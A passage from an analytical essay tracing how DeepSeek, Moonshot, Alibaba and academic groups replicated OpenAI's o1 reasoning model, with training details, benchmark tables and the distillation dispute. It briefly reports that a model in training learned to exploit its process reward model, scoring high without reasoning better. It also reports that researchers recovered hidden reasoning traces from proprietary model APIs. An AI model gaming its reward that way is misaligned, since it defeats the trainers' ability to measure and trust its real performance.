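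Reinforcement learning on a language model tends to level off or break down if the model stops finding new things to try. The graph of training computation showed rivals that OpenAI had avoided this, but not how. Lambert later suggested that OpenAI had limited how far the model could drift during training or used a large and varied set of problems, and probably both.

### What people guessed

Rush thought something involving process rewards was the most likely answer, though the slides do not rank the four. The experts Rush consulted did not all agree. Many were convinced that OpenAI was using something like learning to correct, according to Deciphr AI's machine-made notes on the talk, *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling (o1)*.

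Lambert's first guess, in September, also involved process rewards. Lambert thought that one model wrote several candidates for each step, rated them and continued with the best, partly because of o1-preview's price. It cost nearly as much per token as Anthropic's largest model, Claude 3 Opus, but Lambert doubted that it was any bigger than GPT-4o and concluded that the price reflected extra computation. This was weak evidence, because a company with the only product of its kind can charge more. Lambert also suspected that OpenAI had paid skilled people to write complex examples of reasoning more than a year earlier, and expected an open copy of o1 to be harder to make than one of ChatGPT. Willison, by contrast, expected on the day of the release that other labs would start to replicate some of the results.

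In China, Qingkelab's *万字长文推演OpenAI o1 self-play RL 技术路线* (2024), a long essay on o1's probable technical route, appeared eleven days after the release. The essay criticized OpenAI's key sentence as containing no information, but still drew the main practical lesson from the launch, which was that large gains were available after pretraining and that imitating worked examples would not be enough to get them.

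By December Lambert had changed position and argued that OpenAI could have built o1 with reinforcement learning on final answers alone, perhaps with another model pointing out where failed attempts went wrong. Rush's lecture had prompted the change, but some of the evidence came from Lambert's own work on Tulu 3. When that team ran reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in a chain of thought, though nobody had deliberately taught it to. This removed the main objection to the simplest method, which DeepSeek-R1 soon showed was sufficient.

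### How much of a recipe this was

The announcement ruled out many approaches. A rival could conclude that it should start with an ordinary pretrained language model, give it problems with checkable answers, let it write at length and use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. There are only a few sensible ways to combine these elements, and a lab with thousands of chips could try all four of Rush and Ritter's suggestions at once.

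OpenAI withheld the instructions for making the training work. Rush and Ritter listed several important choices: whether to generate all the attempts before training on them, whether the attempts must come from the latest version of the model, how tightly to hold the model to its starting point, and which learning algorithm to use. If each choice had three options, there would be 81 combinations for each of the four methods, before a team had chosen its problems. Gwern had details like these in mind when arguing that a simple method can take a long time to find. A team could also lose months on the wrong design, as one that followed Lambert's September guess might have.

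A rival that had already run similar experiments could make much better use of the release than a newcomer, because the rival would have working code and some idea of which choices caused trouble.

Most of the clues were available without public access to the model. The scores, the graphs, the sentence about training and the full chains of thought were in the announcement, and much of the rest came from comments by OpenAI's staff. Rivals could use o1-preview to check that the improvement was real and to study its answers and summaries. If OpenAI had published the same announcement without releasing the model, rivals would have known nearly as much about the method, but they would have had less reason to trust the results and no product to compete with.

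## September 2024 to February 2025: how the first copies were made

The first serious rival to o1-preview appeared 69 days after it, on 20 November 2024, when DeepSeek (2024) put a model called R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website and announced that it performed at o1-preview's level on two maths tests. Within 130 days of o1-preview's release, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had models that did about as well as the full o1 on maths, and both had described their methods.

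### The order of the copies

| Model | Date | Days since o1-preview | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 12 September | 0 | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| R1-Lite-Preview (DeepSeek) | 20 November | 69 | 52.5% | 91.6% | – |
| O1 Replication Journey model (Shanghai academics) | 22 November | 71 | 43.3% | 87.2% | – |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 27 November | 76 | 50.0% | 90.6% | 65.2% |
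| o1, December version (OpenAI) | 17 December | 96 | 79.2% | 96.4% | 75.7% |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January | 130 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | 20 January | 130 | 77.5% | 96.2% | – |

The AIME column covers only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points and small differences in score mean little. Most of the scores come from the models' own developers. When DeepSeek tested QwQ, the model scored 50.0% on AIME, as Alibaba had reported, but only 54.5% on the science questions in GPQA, over ten points below Alibaba's figure.

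R1-Lite-Preview was slightly ahead of o1-preview in programming contests, rated 1,450 against 1,428, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, but trailed it on graduate-level science, other coding tasks and logic puzzles. DeepSeek had also reproduced the pattern in OpenAI's test-time graph, with the model scoring 21% on AIME when it used fewer than 1,000 tokens and 66.7% when it used more than 100,000. In the forum thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a user who had spent the day testing the model found it exactly level with o1-preview on high-school competition maths. Someone in the thread was surprised, having thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

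DeepSeek let users read the whole chain of thought, which OpenAI did not. But it had not yet explained how it trained the model, and users could send only 50 messages a day, according to Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model*.

A week later, Alibaba's AI team, Qwen, released QwQ-32B-Preview, which had 32.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than R1 would have. Anyone could download it and use it commercially, though The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities* pointed out that Alibaba had not released enough for others to repeat the training. The model sometimes switched languages or reasoned in loops without reaching an answer. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called it "clearly inspired" by o1. Qwen does not mention o1 in its announcement but lists its own research, including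 process reward models, having language models criticise answers, and reinforcement learning with feedback from a system. Qwen may well have been working on all of these before September, but the announcement gives no dates.

Google followed on 19 December, day 98, with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which also showed its reasoning to users. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, day 165. So the order of release did not follow the companies' budgets, and a late release may only mean that a company had other priorities.

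On maths, R1-Lite-Preview and QwQ matched o1-preview, and R1 and k1.5 matched the full o1. In programming contests, R1 beat 96.3% of human competitors and o1 beat 96.6%. R1 did worse than o1 on a code-editing test (53.3% against 61.7%) and much worse on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). The 2024 maths exam was already on the web when DeepSeek collected its training text, which may have raised R1's score. DeepSeek removed about six million maths documents that overlapped with test questions, but admits that this method misses paraphrases. The 2025 exam is a better check because it took place after the training, and R1 still came close to o1 on it, scoring 75% against 80%.

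### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two models. DeepSeek made the first, R1-Zero, by applying only reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. This method was close to guess and check, the simplest of Rush and Ritter's four suggestions.

DeepSeek started with V3-Base, its own 671-billion-parameter pretrained model, and did not show it any worked solutions. It used a short template that had the model write its reasoning before its answer, and deliberately left out any advice to reflect or to try a particular strategy. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and a program checked each final answer or, for code, ran test cases. DeepSeek rewarded the model for passing these checks and for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

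The training then compared each answer with the others in its group. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. This is the calculation that gave +1.73 for a right answer to the apple problem when four of sixteen attempts succeeded. On a harder problem with one success in sixteen, the right answer gets +3.87 and each wrong one −0.26. A rare success therefore has a large effect on the model, which is useful because it may contain an approach that the model hardly ever tries.

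The full quantity that training tries to increase is, for each group,

J = mean of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip limits how much one answer can add to the objective. If ε were 0.2, for example, making a good answer 30% more likely would add no more than making it 20% more likely. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference version, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

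These terms cover several choices that OpenAI had left outsiders to guess. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference version with the latest model, which let the model drift a long way. In a smaller experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, it did so every 400 steps and set β at only 0.001. That model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and DeepSeek trained on them in 16 batches before collecting new ones, so the answers did not have to come from the latest version.

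DeepSeek's comparison with PPO, the standard algorithm, gives some support to Gwern's argument that a small detail can hide the fact that a method works. PPO did considerably worse than DeepSeek's algorithm on maths problems when one setting was 0.95, the default in most public software, but nearly as well when it was 1.0. PPO also subtracts its penalty for drifting at every token, which can discourage the long answers a reasoning model needs. A team using standard software's default settings could easily have concluded that the whole approach was weak.

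R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over thousands of training steps, just below the 74.4% that OpenAI had published for o1 in September. The expanded version of the paper gives R1-Zero's final score as 77.9%. When the most common of 64 answers to each problem was used, R1-Zero scored 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for o1. Its average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

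This agrees with Brown's account of o1, in which the ability to notice mistakes emerged without anyone designing it. A team could have missed the effect, because an experiment that stopped at step 3,000 would have produced a model that was improving but seldom wrote "wait".

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was not a good product because it mixed languages, its reasoning was hard to read, and it followed instructions poorly. Its programming-contest rating of 1,444 was well below the 1,843 that OpenAI had reported for o1. DeepSeek then built R1 in four stages, again starting from V3-Base.

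DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable chains of thought. To make them, it took R1-Zero's correct answers and had people rewrite some in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. In the second stage, DeepSeek repeated the reinforcement learning and added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it to make the text easier to read.

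In the third stage, the resulting model generated many answers to a larger set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, mostly by reusing the process and some of the data behind its ordinary chat model, V3. It then went back to V3-Base and trained it on all 800,000 examples. The last stage was more reinforcement learning, in which programs checked answers to the reasoning problems and learned reward models scored general answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

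R1-Zero solved 17% of hard programming problems and R1 solved 34%. The later stages added much less on AIME, particularly using the higher figure for R1-Zero. Most of the mathematical ability came from the simple first method, and much of the remaining work went into making the model usable.

The final training took less than twelve days of the 130-day copying lag. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1. It puts the cost at $294,000, including the chips that generated the examples and assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. That figure leaves out the pretraining of V3-Base and earlier experiments. DeepSeek spent the rest of the lag, and whatever time it had put in before September, building a base model, gathering suitable problems and searching for a method.

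### What DeepSeek tried first

DeepSeek says that one of its early failures was the process reward model, the method that most outsiders had suspected was behind o1. In general reasoning, it was hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step was right. Labels from other models were not good enough, and labels from people were too slow to collect at scale. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model, getting high scores without reasoning better. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computation during training.

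DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, following the example of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It had the model mark the steps in its reasoning, used a second network to estimate which partial solutions were promising, and trained both networks on what the search found. But language offers far more possible continuations than a board game. When DeepSeek capped the number it explored from each point, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The second network was also hard to train, and the method depends on that network improving each round. DeepSeek adds that its failures do not prove that either approach cannot produce a good reasoning model.

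A third difficulty was the size of the starting model. DeepSeek first ran its reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers got longer, these models began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek saw gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. This may help to explain why nobody had published such a result before o1. Researchers usually test ideas on small models because they cost less to run, and those tests could have led them to conclude that this method didn't work.

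These failures show that DeepSeek had to rule out two of the popular guesses by experiment and did not get the right design from o1's announcement alone. But the paper does not date the failures. If they came after September 2024, DeepSeek completed the whole search in about four months. If they came earlier, it may have needed o1 only as a reason to keep pursuing the remaining approaches.

In the expanded paper, DeepSeek writes that it did experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024, "prior to the launch of the first reasoning model, OpenAI-o1". With reinforcement learning, that model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fully trained version. The quoted phrase probably refers to the age of the base model, although read literally it would mean that DeepSeek had the essentials of R1-Zero before o1 came out. DeepSeek's stated purpose was to use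 a base model that could not have seen any o1-style reasoning in its training data, and it could have run that experiment at any time, as long as the base model was older than o1.

DeepSeek credits o1 as the first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought at test time, and says that no published method had matched o1's general performance. So DeepSeek took a direction and a standard to aim at from o1. It already had the algorithm, which it had published in February 2024, as well as experience with process rewards and its own large pretrained models. It did not acknowledge using OpenAI's outputs, though OpenAI later accused it of using them. DeepSeek compared its model with the full o1 using OpenAI's published scores, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. That comparison would have been possible even if OpenAI had announced o1 and its scores without releasing the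 model.

### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot AI, whose chatbot is called Kimi, announced k1.5 on the same day as R1. The accompanying paper, *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), describes a similarly simple approach, with no tree search, no process reward model and no value function, a network that estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to succeed. DeepSeek had also dropped the value function, and gives a reason that applies to any reasoning model. When a model often revises its reasoning partway through an answer, the final result is hard to predict from the first half.

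The two companies emphasized different things. Du and colleagues name longer contexts and an improved learning algorithm as main ingredients. Longer contexts give the model room for much longer chains of thought during training. Their model also works with images, whereas R1 takes only text. They also used long chains of thought to train a model that answers briefly, which scored 60.8% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

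Du and colleagues compare their model with o1, which it matched, and say that earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models had not produced competitive results. Moonshot had some version of a reasoning model well before January, since a paper from 25 November lists Kimi among the teams claiming to have replicated o1.

Neither company could have taken the design from the other's paper, because the papers appeared within days of each other. Both may have taken the same hints from o1's launch, since OpenAI had credited reinforcement learning, and Brown and others had said in public that the method was simple. Alternatively, any capable team that tries every approach may end up with simple reinforcement learning. Either way, at least two companies outside the United States with good base models and enough chips were able to find the method within 130 days of the release.

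### The O1 Replication Journey

On the day o1 was released, a group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University began trying to replicate it in public. In the project's first paper, the researchers tried a form of what Rush and Ritter called learning to correct. They used tree search to explore different solutions to a problem, then joined parts of the tree into one path that included wrong turns but ended at the right answer. The tree didn't explain why a step had failed, so they had a language model write an explanation at each wrong turn. They then trained a model on the finished texts, a method they called journey learning. They found tree search slow and expensive.

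By 22 November they had changed course. In *O1 Replication Journey*, the second paper of the project, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) report that they got better results by distilling o1. They collected olympiad-level problems with numerical answers and prompted OpenAI's models to write long solutions with reflection and corrections. OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought, so they had to word the prompts carefully, and they withheld some details of their method because of OpenAI's terms of use. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba model already strong at maths. They first trained it to write longer and more detailed solutions, using answers that a small OpenAI model had expanded, and then trained it on tens of thousands of the distilled solutions.

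The resulting model got 13 of the 30 AIME questions right, against 12 for o1-preview in the group's own test. The group claims in the paper's subtitle to have surpassed o1-preview, but a difference of one question is no evidence of that, and 13 out of 30 (43.3%) is slightly below the 44.6% that OpenAI reported for o1-preview. The model fell well short of o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, which got 21. A more careful conclusion is that an academic group could come close to o1-preview on maths in 71 days by training on OpenAI's outputs, even though OpenAI had hidden the most useful part of them.

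The ability did not carry over evenly to other subjects. The group also trained a general-purpose model on about 10,000 distilled maths solutions, half of them translated into Chinese. The model became better at answering open-ended questions and less likely to agree with a user's false claims. But its score on a test of Chinese factual knowledge dropped from 69% to 63%, and it did worse on one of three safety tests.

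Huang and colleagues were unhappy with their own success. They wrote that distilling o1 was widespread and that many teams did not admit to it, so nobody could tell which of the autumn's announcements rested on new research. They also argued that students who learn only to distil will not learn to invent methods. They do not count the teams involved, so their claim about widespread, often unacknowledged distillation is hard to assess. Of all the early copies, theirs depended most clearly on o1's release. Without public access to the model, they could still have attempted journey learning but could not have distilled o1.

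DeepSeek launched R1-Lite-Preview, with a higher score, two days before the end of the project's timeline. Distillation let a university group with little computing power roughly keep pace with a company, but did not make the group faster than the company.

### Copies of the copies

Once rivals had released models that showed their reasoning, others could copy those instead of o1. The Berkeley group released Sky-T1, its $450 model, on 10 January 2025, 44 days after Alibaba released QwQ and ten days before R1 came out. The group had trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 17,000 solutions written by QwQ, most of them to maths and programming problems. It used o1 only as a target to measure Sky-T1 against.

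DeepSeek made this kind of copying much easier. It released R1 under a licence that, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes, allowed people to train new models on its outputs. DeepSeek also did some of this training itself, using its 800,000 examples to train six smaller models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, about three times GPT-4o's score. For a team with a modest model, training on a stronger model's outputs was more effective than repeating DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the examples scored 72.6%, while one that DeepSeek instead put through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored only 47.0%.

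Other groups tested the recipe within days. At Berkeley, Pan and colleagues published TinyZero, which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game. The player combines given numbers to reach a target, so a program can check the answer. The model began to search through combinations and check its own work, and the computing cost less than $30. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used a similar method, SimpleRL, to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model on 8,000 problems, which doubled the model's AIME score to 33.3%.

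At the end of January, Muennighoff and colleagues released s1, a model trained on 1,000 problems they had selected, with reasoning taken from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. In February, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepScaleR, which added reinforcement learning to the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models.

| Project | Starting model | Training material | AIME 2024 |
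|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 32 billion parameters | 17,000 solutions from QwQ | 43.3% |
| TinyZero | 3 billion | Arithmetic game with automatic checking | – |
| SimpleRL | 7 billion, specialised in maths | 8,000 problems with automatic checking | 33.3% |
| s1 | 32 billion | 1,000 solutions from Gemini | 56.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion, already distilled from R1 | About 40,000 problems with automatic checking | 43.1% |

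Of the five, only TinyZero and SimpleRL did not use another reasoning model's outputs, so they are the better test of whether DeepSeek's published method works for other groups. It worked even on models as small as those that had failed for DeepSeek, though neither resulting model came near o1. Their success does not contradict DeepSeek's experience, since SimpleRL used a base model with a lot of maths in its pretraining and TinyZero had a much easier task.

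The speed of these projects is weak evidence of how quickly a rival could have copied o1 from its announcement. The TinyZero and SimpleRL groups could read in DeepSeek's paper that simple reinforcement learning with automatic checking was enough, and which approaches had failed. A lab trying to match o1 in September 2024 could already use free base models and the algorithm DeepSeek had published in February 2024, but it had to find out for itself that they would be enough.

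## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over whether the release caused the copies

Whichever company released first, the others would have come later, so the order alone doesn't show that o1 caused the copies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google, Moonshot and Anthropic all released reasoning models within 165 days of o1-preview. If each had worked independently and was equally likely to finish at any time in the two years after o1-preview, the chance of all five finishing within 165 days would be (165/730)⁵, or about 1 in 1,700. Something must have caused the releases to cluster. It could have been o1's release, or anything else that reached every lab at about the same time, such as better pretrained models.

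### Proof and motive

The best evidence of what a rival was doing before o1 comes from Moonshot. Its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said in an interview from around the beginning of 2024 that his priority was "lossless long context". He wanted a model that could take in very long texts without losing any details, so that it could remember everything a user had ever told it. The interview was translated into English as *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*.

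Yang had also thought about ideas close to o1. He expected AI to get around the shortage of human text by improving itself, and said that training data was relatively easy to generate for maths and code. He predicted that developers might one day use ten times as much computation to have a model write its own training data as to train it on that data. But these were forecasts about the industry, and he was building a chatbot with a long memory.

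Flood Sung, a Moonshot researcher, wrote in a January 2025 account of k1.5 that one of the company's founders had shown more than a year earlier, using a small model and long arithmetic problems, that long chains of thought worked. Moonshot nevertheless put long context first, largely because long answers were expensive to run. The team decided to pursue long chains of thought after o1 came out. This is good evidence for the milder version of the claim about proof, because Moonshot already had the idea and a small demonstration of its own, and o1 gave it a reason to spend money on the approach.

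The dates fit this account. According to Longport, Moonshot released a maths model called k0-math in November 2024, a model that reasons about images in December, and k1.5 in January. Its earlier work on long context also helped, because a long chain of thought takes up a lot of context, so Moonshot could change direction in September without starting from nothing.

Staff at DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic have said much less in public about what o1 changed. DeepSeek credits o1 with showing the value of longer chains of thought, but it had been using reinforcement learning on maths since at least February 2024 and might have continued without o1.

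A rival's success can also affect a company without teaching it anything technical. In the Chinese magazine *Renwu*, Liu (2026) describes how Moonshot's staff reacted to DeepSeek's sudden fame in early 2025. Recruiters did not know what to tell candidates who also had an offer from DeepSeek. Alex, a member of the algorithm team, remembered being excited because DeepSeek had shown that a little-known Chinese startup could win respect around the world. That reaction came too late to help Moonshot copy o1, since Moonshot released k1.5 on the same day that DeepSeek released R1.

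### Did rivals imitate o1's way of reasoning?

The chains of thought OpenAI published showed o1 identifying mistakes and starting again. A rival could have written training examples of this behavior. DeepSeek did not need to, because R1-Zero developed it during reinforcement learning, but Moonshot did give its model such examples.

Before starting reinforcement learning, Du and colleagues lightly trained k1.5 on a small set of long, checked solutions, which they had produced with carefully worded prompts. In these solutions, a model plans its steps, criticises its intermediate results, reconsiders its approach and explores alternatives. In *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, they report that this training enabled the model to devise its own strategies. The habits shown in the solutions closely resemble those that OpenAI had described in o1. But Du and colleagues present them as essential to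 human reasoning, and a team could have drawn up the same list by watching someone do a hard maths problem.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of DeepSeek's paper published in Nature, acknowledges that V3-Base was trained on many web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. The training data also included a great deal of worked reasoning in maths and code. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened ways of reasoning that were already in that data. But very little of the data can have been o1's own chain of thought, because OpenAI hid all but a few examples.

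DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that predates o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, an exam that did not exist when Alibaba trained the model. Alibaba's own finished version scored 4.6%. So a model can improve a lot through reinforcement learning without having seen any of o1's reasoning, although 18.1% is far below R1's 75% on the same exam.

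Seeing how o1 behaved could still have helped a team that copied none of its output. R1-Zero took thousands of training steps to develop similar behavior, and a team that knew what the result looked like would have had more reason to keep going. Jesse Hoogland argued in *o1 a technical primer* that OpenAI, despite its secrecy, had leaked enough to narrow down the possibilities a great deal. But the clues saved rivals only some of the search for a method. Hoogland correctly concluded that o1 had learned to search within a single chain of thought, without a separate search algorithm, but still had to discuss four hypotheses about the training. DeepSeek tried two approaches that failed before it settled on one that worked.

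### The accusation of distillation

Rumours that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs began with its V3 model in December 2024 and grew after R1. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of this but gave no details. OpenAI told Nolan that Chinese companies were constantly trying to distil leading American models, but declined to provide evidence about DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating.

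The investor Vinod Khosla was more specific, saying that one of his startups had found DeepSeek's model making the same mistakes as o1. This is weak evidence, because models trained on much the same web pages and similar problems will share many mistakes, and V3-Base's training data included text by OpenAI's models anyway.

But the accusation was plausible. Nolan pointed out that o1's visible answers were set out in steps, which might be enough to help train a rival. Huang and colleagues in Shanghai had already come close to o1-preview's maths scores by distilling OpenAI's models.

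DeepSeek answered the accusation during the peer review of the Nature paper, which appeared in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from whatever AI-generated text was already on the web. In the paper's supplement, they add that they did not deliberately include OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pretraining.

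Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure this was true. But he thought other labs' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough to work without OpenAI's examples. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

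Tunstall's argument is more persuasive than DeepSeek's denial because it does not depend on DeepSeek's honesty. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check what went into R1. The denial also covers only reasoning examples in R1, and the paper does not explain how DeepSeek trained R1-Lite-Preview, which came out only 69 days after o1-preview. The replications make it likely that distillation was unnecessary, but the early ones produced models much weaker than R1, so they do not rule out that distillation saved DeepSeek some time.

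The complaints continued in February 2026, when OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both American companies had commercial reasons to complain and wanted their government to act. If the accusations are right, companies that can train reasoning models themselves still find a competitor's outputs useful. But the accusations concern later models, so they provide little evidence of how anyone copied o1 in 2024. Hiding the chain of thought also did not always keep it from outsiders. Willison (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, reported that researchers had recovered hidden reasoning from several companies'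 models. The companies appear to have since fixed the flaw.

### What "independently" meant

In the same week as Sacks's interview, Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on X. He wrote that the R1 paper showed DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. Chen knew how OpenAI had made o1 and had nothing obvious to gain from praising a competitor, so his statement is good evidence that the two methods overlap. The accusation could still be true, because a company can work out a method itself and also use someone else's outputs to save effort.

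Chen was much less able to judge how DeepSeek reached those ideas. A team that reads about o1's results, tries several methods and finds the right one has, in one sense, discovered it independently. But to predict what would happen to a secret advance, one would need to know whether DeepSeek would have found the method without hearing of o1 at all. Chen's post doesn't address that question, and Chen could hardly have known the answer.

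Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his late January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 "essentially replicates what OpenAI has done with o1". Willison quotes him calling R1 "much less interesting" than V3 as innovation or engineering. Amodei suspected that R1 had attracted so much attention partly because users could read its chain of thought.

In a passage that BGR quotes, Amodei also argued that the copying was fast because companies had only begun to scale up this kind of training, so several of them could produce good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model. He thought R1 was probably very cheap to produce, given V3. He expected the number of competitors to fall again once companies spent more on the reinforcement learning.

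Amodei was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China, which gave him a reason to play down what DeepSeek had done with the chips it had. But DeepSeek's later figures support him on cost. Scientific American puts the base model at about $6 million, some twenty times the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1's training. Amodei also estimated that V3 was close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. DeepSeek matched o1 faster than usual, in about four months, but one would expect a cheap stage of training to be copied faster even if the release had given DeepSeek no special help.

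### Why the richer American labs were later

Google and Anthropic had more computing power than DeepSeek, but Google released a reasoning model a month after DeepSeek's preview, and Anthropic released one three months after the preview. If rivals had mainly needed proof that such a model was possible, these two should have been first.

Anthropic's 165 days overstate the time it needed to get the method working, possibly by a lot, because they include time between having a model and releasing it. In his January essay, about four weeks before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Amodei listed the company among those that had found that this training greatly improved performance on maths and programming contests.

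A lab can have several reasons to hold back a reasoning model. The model may write thousands of tokens to answer one question, and a company short of chips may prefer to use those chips for its existing customers. DeepSeek dealt with this by rationing its preview, which would be harder for a company with large paying customers. Safety testing also takes time. A lab might also use an unreleased reasoning model to write training examples for its ordinary models. Outsiders speculated in late 2024 that Anthropic had done this with Claude, but there is no public evidence for it.

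The other possibility is that Google and Anthropic were behind. Google had published work on scoring individual steps, an approach that DeepSeek tried and gave up. Shlegeris's remark that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about reinforcement learning with chain of thought also suggests they were behind. The public dates are not enough to tell. If the two companies were behind, the release may have helped them a great deal, since both had working models within months of it. If they already had such models in September 2024, the release may have affected only their launch dates.

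Distillation is unlikely to explain how either company copied o1 so quickly. Both had large models of their own, and nobody seems to have accused them of training on o1's outputs.

### Rumour, release and publication compared

| What outsiders had | From | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours of Q* and Strawberry | 22 November 2023 | No visible copy of o1 in the 295 days before its release |
| o1-preview and the scores of the full o1, without the method | 12 September 2024 | A match for o1-preview on maths after 69 days, and for the full o1 after 130 |
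| R1 and its method | 20 January 2025 | Small demonstrations within days, and stronger small models within weeks |

We would expect this pattern if disclosure speeds up copying. But the copies in the last row were much easier to make, because they were far weaker than R1. On 6 February 2025, seventeen days after R1 came out, Fortune (2025) reported that several open projects were still trying to reproduce it. Tunstall, who was involved in this work before he refereed the Nature paper, hoped that together they could "decipher the secrets of R1". DeepSeek had released the model and described the method but withheld the training data. Most people also had little reason to repeat the whole process when they could download the model.

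The rumours were uncertain, and they were also a poor guide for rivals. A rival that took "test-time computation" to mean giving an ordinary model more attempts would have gained little. DeepSeek found that taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score from 9.3% to only 13.4%. The large gain came from training, which outsiders knew very little about until the summer of 2024.

The rows of the table are also in chronological order, and conditions for copying improved throughout. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture on this kind of training, cites several sources for the view that such training became workable only with pretrained models from about 2024 onwards. The model needs right answers to learn from. If it solves a problem once in 15 tries, a group of sixteen attempts has a 67% chance of containing at least one right answer. If it solves the problem once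 in 1,000 tries, the chance is 1.6%. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* notes that V3-Base was already better than GPT-4o on the reasoning problems. In the same article, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explained that if the right answer is among a model's 15 or so most likely guesses, training can move it to the top.

This weakens the contrast between the first two rows. Some rivals may have believed the Q* reports in November 2023 but been unable to act on them because their models were not good enough. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B showed that at least one freely available model was good enough by August 2024. So rivals might have started to succeed in autumn 2024 even if OpenAI had said nothing.

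Funding and software had also improved. Interconnects' *An unexpected RL renaissance* compares the response to R1 with the rush to imitate ChatGPT in 2023, when immature tools and a lack of data made full replications rare. By early 2025, AI companies had already raised money, and stable free software for reinforcement learning was available. The groups that reproduced parts of R1 in a few days relied on years of other people's work as well as DeepSeek's paper.

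A better comparison comes from the autumn of 2024. OpenAI announced the full o1 in September but did not release it until 5 December, 46 days before R1 and k1.5 matched it. (The version dated 17 December was an update.) Moonshot had been releasing reasoning models since November, and DeepSeek had launched its preview that month, so both must have done most of the work while they knew the full o1 only from its published scores. They could already use o1-preview, or at least read about other people's experience with it, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of an announcement, but it does suggest that public access to the stronger model added little.

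### How much difference the release made

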